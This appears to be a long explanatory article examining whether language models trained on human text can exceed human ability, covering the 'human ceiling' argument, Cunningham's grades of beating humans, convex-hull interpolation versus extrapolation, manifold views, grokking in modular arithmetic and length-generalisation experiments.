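# Whether models trained on human data can exceed human ability

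## Learning from human data and the argument for a human ceiling

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that takes in text and continues it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train a model to predict what people wrote, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Because the training starts from human text, some researchers argue that the model can never exceed human ability. This supposed limit is called the human ceiling. The same question arose before today's language models, for chess, backgammon and Go programs that learned from records of human games.

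### How a language model learns from text

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. The probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To write, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next token.

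Training adjusts the weights so that the token that really comes next in the human text receives more probability. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for each position in the text is

loss = −log p(true next token).

In the textbook's example, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the next word is "all", and about 2.53 if it is "that". A model that gave the true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The training program averages the loss over long passages, works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the average, and changes each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over the whole collection of text. Nobody has to label the data, because the next word in the text is the correct answer.

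A model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the frequencies with which people write each continuation, whether or not people's habits are good ones. Suppose that after a certain sentence six writers in ten continue with one word and four with another. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.98, even if the more common word is the right one.

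To copy those frequencies, a model has to learn more than grammar. Jurafsky and Martin point out that it needs some arithmetic to complete a sentence about the square root of 4, and some literary history to say who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. It also picks up prejudice. If professors in the data are usually "he", the model learns to call them "he" too.

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples are drawn. For language models, it consists mostly of web pages, along with books, code, encyclopedias and academic papers. Dolma, a public collection that Jurafsky and Martin describe, holds three trillion tokens. Developers shape the distribution by filtering out duplicates and favouring pages that resemble reference sources such as Wikipedia.

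The support of a distribution is the set of inputs or outputs with nonzero probability. The support of human chess play includes a rare move that one player in ten thousand would find, but not a move that no human would ever make. Inputs are out of distribution if the training distribution gives them little or no probability.

Any collection of text is a tiny sample from its distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber those that three trillion tokens could contain. A useful model therefore has to generalise, which means doing well on examples outside the sample. A low loss on the training text does not prove that it generalises, because a large enough network can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still fail on new ones. Developers check by testing the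 model on text they kept out of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives an example: a model trained on enough 19th-century English romantic poetry can recognise new poems in that style and write its own. This is generalisation inside the training distribution. Generalisation beyond it is harder, and much of the dispute about the ceiling concerns whether it happens at all.

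A trained model can also give quite different output depending on how the program draws tokens from it. The main setting is the temperature, written τ. The network first computes a raw score for each token, and the program divides the scores by τ before turning them into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(score/τ) / (sum of exp(score/τ) over all tokens).

The scores in the four-word example are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which give the probabilities above at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probability of the most likely word, "all", rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and that of "that" falls to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" reaches 0.95. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's weights, but at a low temperature the model no longer copies its sources faithfully. If six people in ten answer a question correctly, a model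 that copies them perfectly at a temperature of 1 is right 60% of the time, and at a temperature close to zero it is right every time.

Training a model only to predict text produces a base model. Two further stages usually follow. The first is instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the model with the same loss on a smaller collection of instructions and good responses. This is still imitation, but of a more select group of writers. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training program makes those that earn a reward more likely.

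Whether a human ceiling applies depends a good deal on the source of the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the reward reflects their preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from checking whether the output is correct, for instance whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is right. People choose the problems and the checks, but they don't have to show the model any solutions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in ability since January 2025 have come increasingly from this later training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and less from larger models alone. The leading models of 2026 are therefore not purely predictors of human text.

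### The argument and its premises

The argument for a human ceiling is seldom written out in full. Its parts are these:

1. A model generalises only by interpolating within its training distribution, that is, by filling in between the examples it has seen.
2. That distribution is what humans produced.
3. Reproducing or blending what humans produced cannot beat the humans who produced it.
4. Training after the text-prediction stage adds no new ability.

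It follows that a language model's ability is at best human. The first three premises limit the base model to human ability, and premise 4 extends that limit to the finished model. Refuting any one premise breaks the argument, though a ceiling might still exist for some other reason.

A thought experiment in *Language models* (Misra, 2025) shows the appeal of premise 1. It imagines a model trained only on physics from before 1915 and given unlimited computing power. Misra expects that the model could refine Newtonian approximations and connect existing results in creative ways, but would never arrive at Einstein's relativity, because that required giving up absolute time, and with it the framework in which all the training examples were written. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) similarly argues that a language model could plausibly prove theorems from established premises but is "structurally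 incapable" of the leap by which a scientist arrives at new premises. Neither the thought experiment nor Zahavy's position paper is an empirical test. Misra and Zahavy also concede more than premise 1 in its plain form allows, since deriving new theorems from old premises can take a model well past what anyone has written.

Premise 2 is only roughly true of base models. People did not write all the text they put on the web, which includes games between chess engines, instrument readings and the output of computer programs. Developers also add synthetic data generated by algorithms or other models. And when people did write the text, they were often recording facts about the world, such as the position of Mars, which the astronomer Tycho Brahe wrote down each night.

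The intuition behind premise 3 is that a copy cannot be better than its original. Before setting out to refute this in *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues explain that a generative model is trained only to match the probabilities in its data, so one might not expect it to outperform the people who supplied the data. The intuition is strongest when the data comes from one demonstrator, meaning a person or program whose behaviour the model is trained on, and much weaker when it comes from a crowd whose members know different things and make different mistakes.

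Premise 4 is most persuasive for training on human ratings. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, observes that such training still depends on what people know, because raters may mark down a brilliant answer that looks to them like a mistake. This reasoning does not apply to rewards that come from an automatic check. Defending premise 4 there requires claiming that the rewards only make a model produce more often what its base model could already produce occasionally. Researchers have tested this claim.

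David Silver, a leading figure behind DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, holds a version of the argument for a human ceiling, as do Misra, Zahavy and David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject it in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, as does Tom Cunningham in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023). The Decoder reports that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still believe language models can go a long way.

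People who accept a ceiling disagree about how high it is. Cropley's is the lowest. According to the University of South Australia (2025), Cropley calculated that the creativity of language models can reach at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and equated this with the level of an average human, below that of any professional. Silver's ceiling is far higher. In a podcast that Kahn quotes, Silver called language models powerful but constrained by human knowledge, and said that the aim should be "to go beyond what humans know". A model could stay under that ceiling and still outdo every individual alive. Silver's ceiling also applies only to learning from people, not to machines in general. With the computer scientist Richard Sutton, Silver has called for an "era of experience" in which systems learn by reinforcement from the results of their own actions.

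A ceiling set by training data need not match human ability. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) presents a theory in which every task has a maximum reliability that no model can exceed, whatever its size or design. The mixture of tasks in the training data sets this maximum. Errors that build up as the model generates tokens lower it, while examples in the prompt, retrieved documents and tools raise it. If the theory is right, it explains why models stop improving at different levels on different tasks. But the theory does not base the maximum on human performance, so anyone using it to argue for a human ceiling would have to show separately that the two are equal.

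### What counts as exceeding humans

Whether a model "beats humans" depends on which humans we compare it with and how we combine their results. Cunningham distinguishes four grades of beating humans. Let a be the correct answer to a question, m the model's answer, and hᵢ the answer of person i, with n people in total. The error of an answer is its squared distance from the correct answer, and E is the average over all the questions.

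A small example shows how the grades can differ. Two questions both have the correct answer 0. Person A answers 0 and 4, and Person B answers 4 and 0. A model trained on both people's answers gives the average, 2, each time, so its squared error is 4 on each question.

| Grade | Whose error the model has to match or beat | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average individual | E[(a − m)²] ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] | 4 against 8: met |
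| Medium | The averaged human answer | E[(a − m)²] ≤ E[(a − (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ)²] | 4 against 4: met, by a tie |
| Strong | The best individual | E[(a − m)²] ≤ minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] | 4 against 8: met |
| Super-strong | The best human on each question | E[(a − m)²] ≤ E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²] | 4 against 0: not met |

Each person is perfect on one question and off by 4 on the other, for a squared error of 16 on that question and 8 on average. The model is slightly wrong on both questions, but its average squared error is lower than either person's. It still falls short of the super-strong grade because one person answered each question perfectly. No real person reaches that standard either, since it is the score a panel would get if it always knew which member to believe.

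Cunningham notes that the medium and strong grades have no fixed order. In the example, the averaged answer (error 4) is harder to match than the best individual (error 8). If A had instead answered both questions correctly and B had answered 4 to both, the averaged answer would still have an error of 4, but the best individual would have none. A crowd's averaged answer is hard to match when its members make different mistakes, but easy to match when it consists of one expert and many people who all make the same mistake.

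Cunningham thinks that imitation can easily reach the first three grades by cancelling out random errors and combining what different specialists know, but argues that a model needs something more to reach the super-strong grade. It might combine pieces of knowledge that no one person holds together, start from better assumptions about how the world is built, or draw on tacit knowledge, which people use in their judgements but cannot state. However, plain averaging can meet even the highest grade when people's errors fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the truth is 0 and two people answer −2 and 2, their average is exactly right, though neither person is. In the worked example, both people err in the same direction, so their errors do not cancel.

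All four grades presuppose a correct answer that does not depend on human opinion, and many tests have no such answer available. A sentence means roughly what competent readers take it to mean, so a model can be more consistent than most readers but can hardly understand the sentence better than all of them. In image recognition, by contrast, people can be wrong about whether a photograph shows a dog. Yet the usual tests treat human labels as the truth, so a model that correctly identified a dog the labellers missed would lose a point. Cunningham suggests taking new photographs of known dogs, or blurring old ones, so that the tester knows the answer independently of what people see. Without a method like this, a test can hide superhuman performance. Cunningham acknowledged that evidence of such performance was lacking in 2023, but this was partly because of how researchers measured it.

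The grades also apply task by task. Calculators have long beaten everyone at arithmetic, and chess programs beat everyone at chess. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* explains that writers on AI call such systems narrow because people can do a far wider range of things. A model that exceeds humans at one task may do very badly at another. But the ceiling argument is a universal claim about what a model can learn from human data, so one clear counterexample on a single task is enough to refute it.

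Whether a model surpasses humans depends on what it is compared with, as well as on how the humans are scored. A model may exceed its training inputs by correctly answering questions that were not in the data, such as the sum of two numbers that never appeared together. Every useful model does this to some extent, but it is little evidence of how the model's ability compares with people's. A program that has learned from beginners can respond to a chess position nobody has seen before and still play like a beginner.

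A model may also exceed its best demonstrator, by scoring higher than any single person or program whose behaviour it learned from. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence. It corresponds to Cunningham's strong grade, with the demonstrators as the humans being compared. A model can achieve it without knowing anything new. For example, a model that answered medical questions like the best doctor in the data and legal questions like the best lawyer would outscore both across the two fields, even though someone already knew each answer.

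Finally, a model may exceed everything humans know by producing a correct result that no person had. A new mathematical proof counts on the ordinary reading of "everything humans know", because nobody would say that people knew a theorem all along just because it follows from axioms they wrote down long ago. Models have recently produced such results. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not solve. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the organisations behind the proof-checking language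 Lean confirmed the proof the next day.

Different parts of the ceiling argument concern different ones of these achievements. Premise 1 is about training inputs, premise 3 is about demonstrators, and the conclusion, at least in Silver's version, is about the whole of human knowledge. Evidence that a model handles unfamiliar inputs therefore counts against premise 1 but not premise 3, and a chess model that outplays its teachers counts against premise 3 but not premise 1. The Riemann proof counts against the conclusion, for models as developers now train them. It doesn't show which premise is false, because Claude's training, like that of other leading models, went well beyond predicting human text.

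## Interpolation and extrapolation

Premise 1 of the ceiling argument is that a model only fills in between the examples it has seen. Researchers mean several different things by this, some true and some false. The strictest meaning comes from geometry, where one can calculate whether a new input lies between the old ones.

### The convex hull

A neural network takes each input as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, which can be treated as one point in a space of 784 dimensions. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. In the strict sense, interpolation is predicting at a point inside the convex hull of the training examples, and extrapolation is predicting at a point outside it.

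Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, describe a test that works in any number of dimensions. A point z lies in the hull of the training points x₁ to xₙ if it is a weighted average of them:

z = y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ, where no weight yᵢ is negative and the weights add up to 1.

The convex hull of the three training points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) is a triangle. The point (1, 1) lies inside it because it is half of the first point plus a quarter of each of the others. The point (3, 3) lies outside because it would need the weights −½, ¾ and ¾, one of which is negative. Yet both its coordinates are within the training points' range of 0 to 4. A model may have to extrapolate for a combination of values even when each value appeared in its training data.

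Extrapolation is usually riskier than interpolation. Suppose a model has to learn a curve from the points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). Both x² and x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) pass through all three. At 2.5 the two curves are close, with values of 6.25 and 5.875, but at 10 their values are 100 and 604. The training points fit both curves equally well, and choosing the wrong one matters far more at a distance from the points than between them. However, Barbiero and colleagues note that a point just outside the hull can be easier than one inside it, if the outside point has training examples close by and the inside point is in a large empty area.

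### Why new inputs almost never fall inside the hull

Until a few years ago, deep learning researchers generally assumed that their models do not extrapolate, according to *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025). Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, applied the strict definition and reached the opposite conclusion. They began with a theorem about points scattered evenly and at random through a ball in d dimensions. As they state it, a new point will almost certainly fall inside the hull of N earlier points if N is above the following threshold, and almost certainly outside if N is below it:

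N = 2^(d/2) / d.

For 20 dimensions this is 2¹⁰/20, or about 51 points. For 100 dimensions it is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion, nearly four times the number of tokens in the Dolma collection.

These figures are much too low. The formula gives the number of random points one can draw before any of them lands inside the hull of the others, which happens long before the hull fills most of the ball. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) reports thresholds, proved by other mathematicians, for how many earlier points are needed before a new point is likely to land inside their hull. They are roughly d^(d/2) for a ball and 2.14^d for a cube. Both hold in the limit of very many dimensions, so the numbers below are only rough estimates.

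| Dimensions | Formula in Balestriero and colleagues | Ball | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 | 10¹³ | 4 million |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10³³ |

The mistake therefore makes the 2021 paper's case look weaker than it is. No training set will ever contain 10³³ examples, let alone 10¹⁰⁰. The numbers are this large because a ball in many dimensions has almost all its volume near the surface. The outermost tenth of the radius holds 19% of the area in two dimensions and 99.997% of the volume in 100 dimensions. A new point almost always lies near the surface, and the hull can contain it only if there are training points still further out on every side.

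Real data do not fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet (both photographs). They measured the share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images, using first a small patch from the centre of each image and then larger patches. The share fell exponentially as the patches grew, and became negligible long before they reached the size of the whole image. The largest patches held 147 numbers, which is 19% of an MNIST image and less than 1% of an ImageNet image. The result was the same when they shrank the whole images instead of cropping them.

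A network's inner layers turn each picture into a new list of numbers, called an embedding. Pictures of similar things have embeddings that lie close together, so interpolation might happen among embeddings rather than raw pixels. To check, Balestriero and colleagues took embeddings of 512 numbers from a network trained on ImageNet and kept a few of the numbers at random. When they kept 10, 90% of the ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of about a million training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

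"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defined interpolation as occurring when a new sample falls within the convex hull of the training data, and concluded that above about 100 dimensions this "almost surely never happens". It argued that being outside the hull could not be a sign that a model would fail, because models that had reached superhuman performance on some tasks were extrapolating all the time. It also called for a better geometric definition of interpolation and extrapolation.

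Premise 1 is therefore false on the strict reading. The tests used images, but the same geometry applies to language models, which also work on lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This does little to refute a human ceiling, though, because the strict definition counts even an ordinary handwritten 7 as extrapolation if nobody has written exactly that 7 before. Someone who believes in a ceiling can accept the whole result and reply that by extrapolation they never meant leaving the hull.

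### Measuring along the data

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) made a reply of this kind, accepting that high-dimensional hulls are nearly always too small but arguing that the hull should not be measured in those dimensions.

The same prediction can count as interpolation or extrapolation depending on how we describe the data. Suppose all the training examples are points on a circle. If we describe each point by its two coordinates, the hull is a polygon with its corners on the circle, so any new point on the circle falls outside the hull, however many examples there are. If we instead describe each point by its angle, a new point at 45° lies between examples at 40° and 50°, and predicting there is interpolation.

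The circle also shows why the hull is a poor guide to difficulty. With a million evenly spaced examples, every new point on the circle is within about three millionths of a radius of a known one, but it is outside the hull of their coordinates. The centre of the circle is inside the hull, although it is a full radius away from every example.

According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data such as photographs, speech and text lie on or near manifolds with far fewer dimensions than the raw data. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface in a space with more dimensions than it has itself. A circle drawn on paper is an example, because each point on it has two coordinates but the angle alone is enough to locate it. In 784-pixel images, handwritten digits vary in slant, thickness and shape, but most possible pixel settings look like static.

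Balestriero and colleagues had considered this possibility in simulations. When they drew points from a bent curve, which is itself one-dimensional, the number of examples needed to cover new points still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve bent through. The number stayed constant only when the data lay in a flat subspace. This result holds for a hull measured in the surrounding space, but on a bent manifold one can also measure along the bend, as with the angle on the circle.

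Bonnasse-Gahot tested whether image classifiers interpolate in a space with few dimensions, using networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The last hidden layer of each network represented an image as 128 numbers. An autoencoder was trained to compress these into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstruct the original 128. When Bonnasse-Gahot fed the reconstructions back into the classifier, eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough for it to classify images as well as before. Nearly all the test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images in these small spaces, but not in the 128-dimensional layer. The networks that classified best also needed the fewest dimensions.

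With 16 numbers, only about half the test images fell inside the hull, which made it possible to compare images inside and outside. Bonnasse-Gahot used a statistical model to predict whether the network would classify an image correctly, based on whether the image was in the hull and how far it was from the nearest training image. Distance was the stronger predictor, while the effect of being in the hull was inconsistent across networks and datasets. Images far from the training data were more often misclassified even inside the hull, and images close to it tended to be classified correctly even outside. A simple network on the CIFAR photographs departed from this pattern for some measures of distance, but that network performed poorly overall.

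Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that both accounts are probably right. Most predictions of deep networks are extrapolation when measured in the surrounding space and close to interpolation when measured along the manifold. Choosing a space is not enough to predict whether a model will succeed. Freeborn cites an experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in which a network that had learned to copy even numbers failed on odd ones, although every odd number lies between two even ones on the number line.

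*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) defines closeness more precisely, by comparing how the network's output on each input would respond to small changes in the weights. Two inputs are close if training on one would also change the output on the other. A network trained on handwritten digits was fairly accurate on printed versions of seven of the ten digits and poor on the other three, and accuracy was higher on digits closer to the training data. In another test, digits left out of training did not form separate groups by this measure, even after training had clearly separated the familiar ones. The paper concludes that such networks mainly memorise and interpolate. Like the experiments of 2021 and 2022, these used small networks and simple images, so they are weak evidence about a model trained on trillions of tokens.

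### Fitting the training data exactly

Deep learning theorists use "interpolation" to mean fitting the training data, regardless of where a new input lies. A network that fits all its training examples exactly, or nearly so, is in the "interpolation regime". *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes finding a function that passes exactly through the data from interpolation in the everyday sense, which is predicting a value that is not in the data. Both curves in the earlier example interpolate in the theorists' sense because each passes through all three points, although they differ by 504 at x = 10.

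The regime interests theorists because models in it can do well on new examples, which older statistical thinking did not predict. A model flexible enough to fit every training example was expected to fit the errors in them too, and so to do badly on new ones. Freeborn recounts the experiments that overturned this expectation. In 2017, researchers showed that networks with millions of weights could fit random labels, and that networks of the same design still generalised well when the labels were real. Later experiments found double descent, in which a network's error on new examples first falls as the network grows, then rises around the size at which it can just fit the whole training set, and then falls again. One explanation is that the training method favours simple solutions among the many that fit.

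Part of this can now be explained mathematically. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) reviews results on kernel methods, which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples and are easier to analyse than networks. A kernel method that fits its data exactly cannot generalise if the number of dimensions stays fixed, but it can if the number of dimensions grows with the number of examples.

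For language models, even this regime may be the wrong one to study. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) notes that these models reach a low loss on new text as well as on their training text, and argues that theorists should study the "saturation regime", where the loss on new text is as low as it can go. Two models in that regime can predict ordinary text equally well and still behave differently on text that the training distribution never produces.

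None of this supports the claim that models trained on human data can't exceed human ability. An exact fit describes how a model performs on examples it has already seen, but a limit on its ability would have to apply to new ones. Citing the "interpolation regime" as proof that networks merely interpolate between human examples confuses two meanings of "interpolate."

### Moving along a learned manifold

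The best-supported version of premise 1 comes from François Chollet, a deep learning researcher. The chapter "Fundamentals of machine learning" in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* explains generalisation as interpolation on the manifold of the training data. Averaging the pixels of two handwritten digits usually gives a blur that isn't a digit, but moving from one to the other along the manifold gives a series of valid digits. A trained network has learned roughly where the manifold runs, so it can handle new points on it. The chapter concludes that such models "can only make sense of inputs that are very close" to their training data.

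Bonnasse-Gahot's results fit this picture well. But the picture describes a limit on which inputs a model can handle, while a human ceiling would limit how good its answers are compared with people's. To infer the second limit from the first, we would need to know that better-than-human answers require leaving the manifold.

Often they do not. Tycho Brahe, as Freeborn notes, could predict positions of Mars by interpolating in the records, without any grasp of the laws behind them. An astronomer can do this by hand because the planet's position changes smoothly with a single quantity, time. A network can interpolate among millions of measurements that depend on hundreds of quantities at once, which no person can do. The method is the same, and the result exceeds human ability. This works because the training data are measurements. Interpolating between people's answers gives something like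 the answers people would have given, and any ceiling then comes from premise 3, the claim that a copy cannot beat its original. (Cunningham also speaks of interpolation between people, which raises the separate question of how a model combines their knowledge.)

For language, it is harder to say what the manifold contains. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) avoids the geometry by counting any text in the support of the training distribution as interpolation. It then considers models in a family that match perfectly on the support, and defines the family's extrapolation uncertainty as the most they can disagree on text up to a given distance from it. This uncertainty is zero at distance zero and grows with distance, much as the gap between the two curves did.

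On this definition, a model could stay within human data and still exceed human ability. The support of human writing includes everything that somebody might write, including correct proofs that nobody has found yet, as long as each line is one a mathematician might write. Similarly, a chess program that always played the best move within the support of human play would beat every human player, though its ability would still have a ceiling. A real model may fail to select the best move or the correct proof, but it would be interpolating whether it succeeded or failed.

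*Deep Manifold Part 2* (2025) takes the idea further by arguing that, as training data spreads across more fields, the separate pieces of manifold join up and the difference between interpolation and extrapolation disappears. On this view, both are movement along one large manifold, and discovery consists of following directions that people have not followed. If this is right, premise 1 is true but does not rule out new discoveries, since they would count as interpolation too. The argument does not explain how a model would find the directions worth following.

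### Recombining what was seen

In public debate, "interpolation" often means recombining pieces of the training data. This loose usage makes the ceiling argument seem stronger than it is, because it conflates a narrow claim with a broad one.

Freeborn reviews attempts to extract training text from language models and reports that they reproduce some passages word for word, but that this is extremely rare compared with the rest of their output. This is evidence against the narrow claim that models combine memorised passages, which would keep them close to what people have already written.

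In a broad sense, everything a model produces is a new arrangement of familiar elements, and the same is true of what people produce. A new proof combines known symbols, definitions and rules of inference, and a new chess strategy combines legal moves. Recombination in this sense includes most of what we call discovery, so it doesn't limit models to human ability.

### What the mathematics implies about unfamiliar inputs

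Some writers still present the limit as a mathematical fact about neural networks. An appendix to *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) has the title "Strong interpolation, nonexistent extrapolation". It starts from a classical theorem: for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K, and any margin of error ε, there is a network g with

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K.

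Since the theorem guarantees nothing outside K, the appendix concludes that a network "knows nothing outside the support of the data". This does not follow, because the theorem does not involve data or training, and K can be any bounded region, including one much larger than the area the examples cover. The lack of a guarantee outside K also does not prove that a network must fail there.

The appendix makes a better argument when it describes how networks behave outside the training region. Many networks build their functions from straight pieces joined at kinks, and beyond the last kink the function continues in a straight line. If such a network followed x² closely up to x = 3 and then kept the slope it had reached there, which is 6, it would give 51 at x = 10 instead of 100. This is a real weakness of networks that fit curves to raw numbers.

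How well a network performs outside its training data also depends on the function it is learning. In *Into the danger zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) study functions so smooth that their behaviour in one region strongly constrains their behaviour elsewhere. They derive how fast the error shrinks on test inputs beyond the training region, and how far beyond it extrapolation stays reliable. Adding dimensions can extend this reliable region if the function becomes smoother in its later coordinates. They also note that in scientific applications, trained networks often do well much further from their training data than older guarantees suggested.

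These results apply to physical quantities that vary smoothly. Text is different, because changing one word can turn a true statement into a false one. For language models, only experiments can show how far a learned pattern holds beyond the training data.

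## Learned rules and inputs unlike the training data

In experiments, models sometimes fail on inputs outside their training distribution and sometimes succeed, although Premise 1 also implies that they would fail. The training data alone do not determine the outcome, because many different functions fit the same examples.

### Why the examples leave the answer open

Suppose a model is trained on ten examples, with inputs from 0 to 9 and each output equal to its input. At least three functions fit these examples. A lookup table stores the ten pairs and gives no output for any other input. The straight line f(x) = x gives 10 for the input 10. The periodic function f(x) = x mod 10 gives 0, the remainder after dividing 10 by 10. The straight line is right if the examples come from counting sheep, and the periodic function is right if they come from a single-digit counter. The ten examples are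 the same in both cases, so no method could determine the right function from them alone. Repeating them would not help, but adding an example with the input 10 would show which of the two is right.

A learner that answers at all must therefore prefer some functions to others before it sees any data. This preference is its inductive bias. In a neural network, it comes from the network's design and how developers train it. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) describes the same problem for transformers, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. The data fit some competing behaviours equally well until the training sequences reach a length that depends on the task.

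Addition shows how much the bias matters. A transformer usually receives the position of each token as extra numbers, called a position embedding. An absolute embedding gives a digit's place in the whole text, such as seventh token, while a relative one gives the distance between two digits. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) trained networks of both kinds to add numbers of up to five digits, and all learned to do so perfectly. The best networks with absolute embeddings were right 3.1% of the time on six-digit numbers and always wrong on longer ones. Networks with relative embeddings still reached 21.3% on 20-digit numbers. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) instead marked each digit's place within its own number. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their networks added 100-digit numbers with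 up to 99% accuracy. A fair objection is that the people who chose this embedding already knew how addition works.

### A network that learned to add on a circle

A network can also learn a rule that nobody built in. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of operation tables, such as the table for division mod 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about its size or its neighbours. When trained on half the division table, the network was almost perfect on that half within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become almost perfect. Power and colleagues named this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

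In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network had learned. The network's task was to add two numbers mod 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. They trained it on 30% of these, about 3,830. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it correctly answered nearly all the remaining pairs. Random guessing would have been right less than 1% of the time.

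The network adds by rotation, as on a clock face with 113 hours. For 100 + 50, it turns through 100/113 of a circle and then another 50/113. Together these make one full turn and 37/113 of another, and 37 is the correct answer. The network does this at five speeds, so that each unit counts as k/113 of a turn, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. It combines the two turns using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. It then gives each possible answer c a score, which is roughly

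score(c) = sum over the five values of k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Every term equals 1 if c is correct. A single speed would not be enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well. For 100 + 50 and k = 14, the wrong answer 45 gets 0.998. But for k = 35 it gets −0.99, and over all five speeds it totals only about 1.4, against 5 for the correct answer 37. (The real network weights the speeds unequally.)

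When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance, but when they removed all the others, it performed slightly better. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures.

A lookup table would have fitted the training pairs just as well, so something in the training favoured the rule. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments it was weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually learned the rotation method as well. The sudden improvement came after that, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, their networks did not generalise.

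Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, give a theoretical reason for the delay. Early in training, a network behaves much like a similarity-based kernel method. They prove that if a network's design treats all symbols alike, it must see at least a fixed share of the addition table to do well on modular addition in this phase. Networks that have left this phase can do well with far fewer examples. This counts against the view that networks can only blend the examples nearest to a new input.

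However, Power and colleagues' networks never learned x³ + xy² + y mod 97, even when trained on 95% of the table. More importantly for premise 1, both groups picked their training pairs at random, so each number in the mod-113 table appeared in dozens of them. The test pairs were therefore new combinations of numbers the network had already seen. A network that had never seen the symbol for 57 would have no way to place it on the circle. These experiments show that networks can learn a rule rather than a table, but they did not test them on a different distribution.

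### Longer inputs

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the inputs it receives later. One common test is length generalisation, in which a model is trained on short problems and then tested on longer ones.

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on inputs of 8 to 32 items and tested them on up to 256. They tried 27 designs for each task, combining three sizes with nine ways of marking position, and trained each design five times. A network passed if it scored at least 90%, after a correction for guessing, at every length. Some networks passed a task of deciding which of two symbols was more common. Five of the 27 designs passed a lookup task, in which the network had to find an earlier copy of a symbol and report what came after it. On one task with nested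 brackets, only one run of one design passed. No way of marking position worked for every task, and no network could tell whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, even on its training data.

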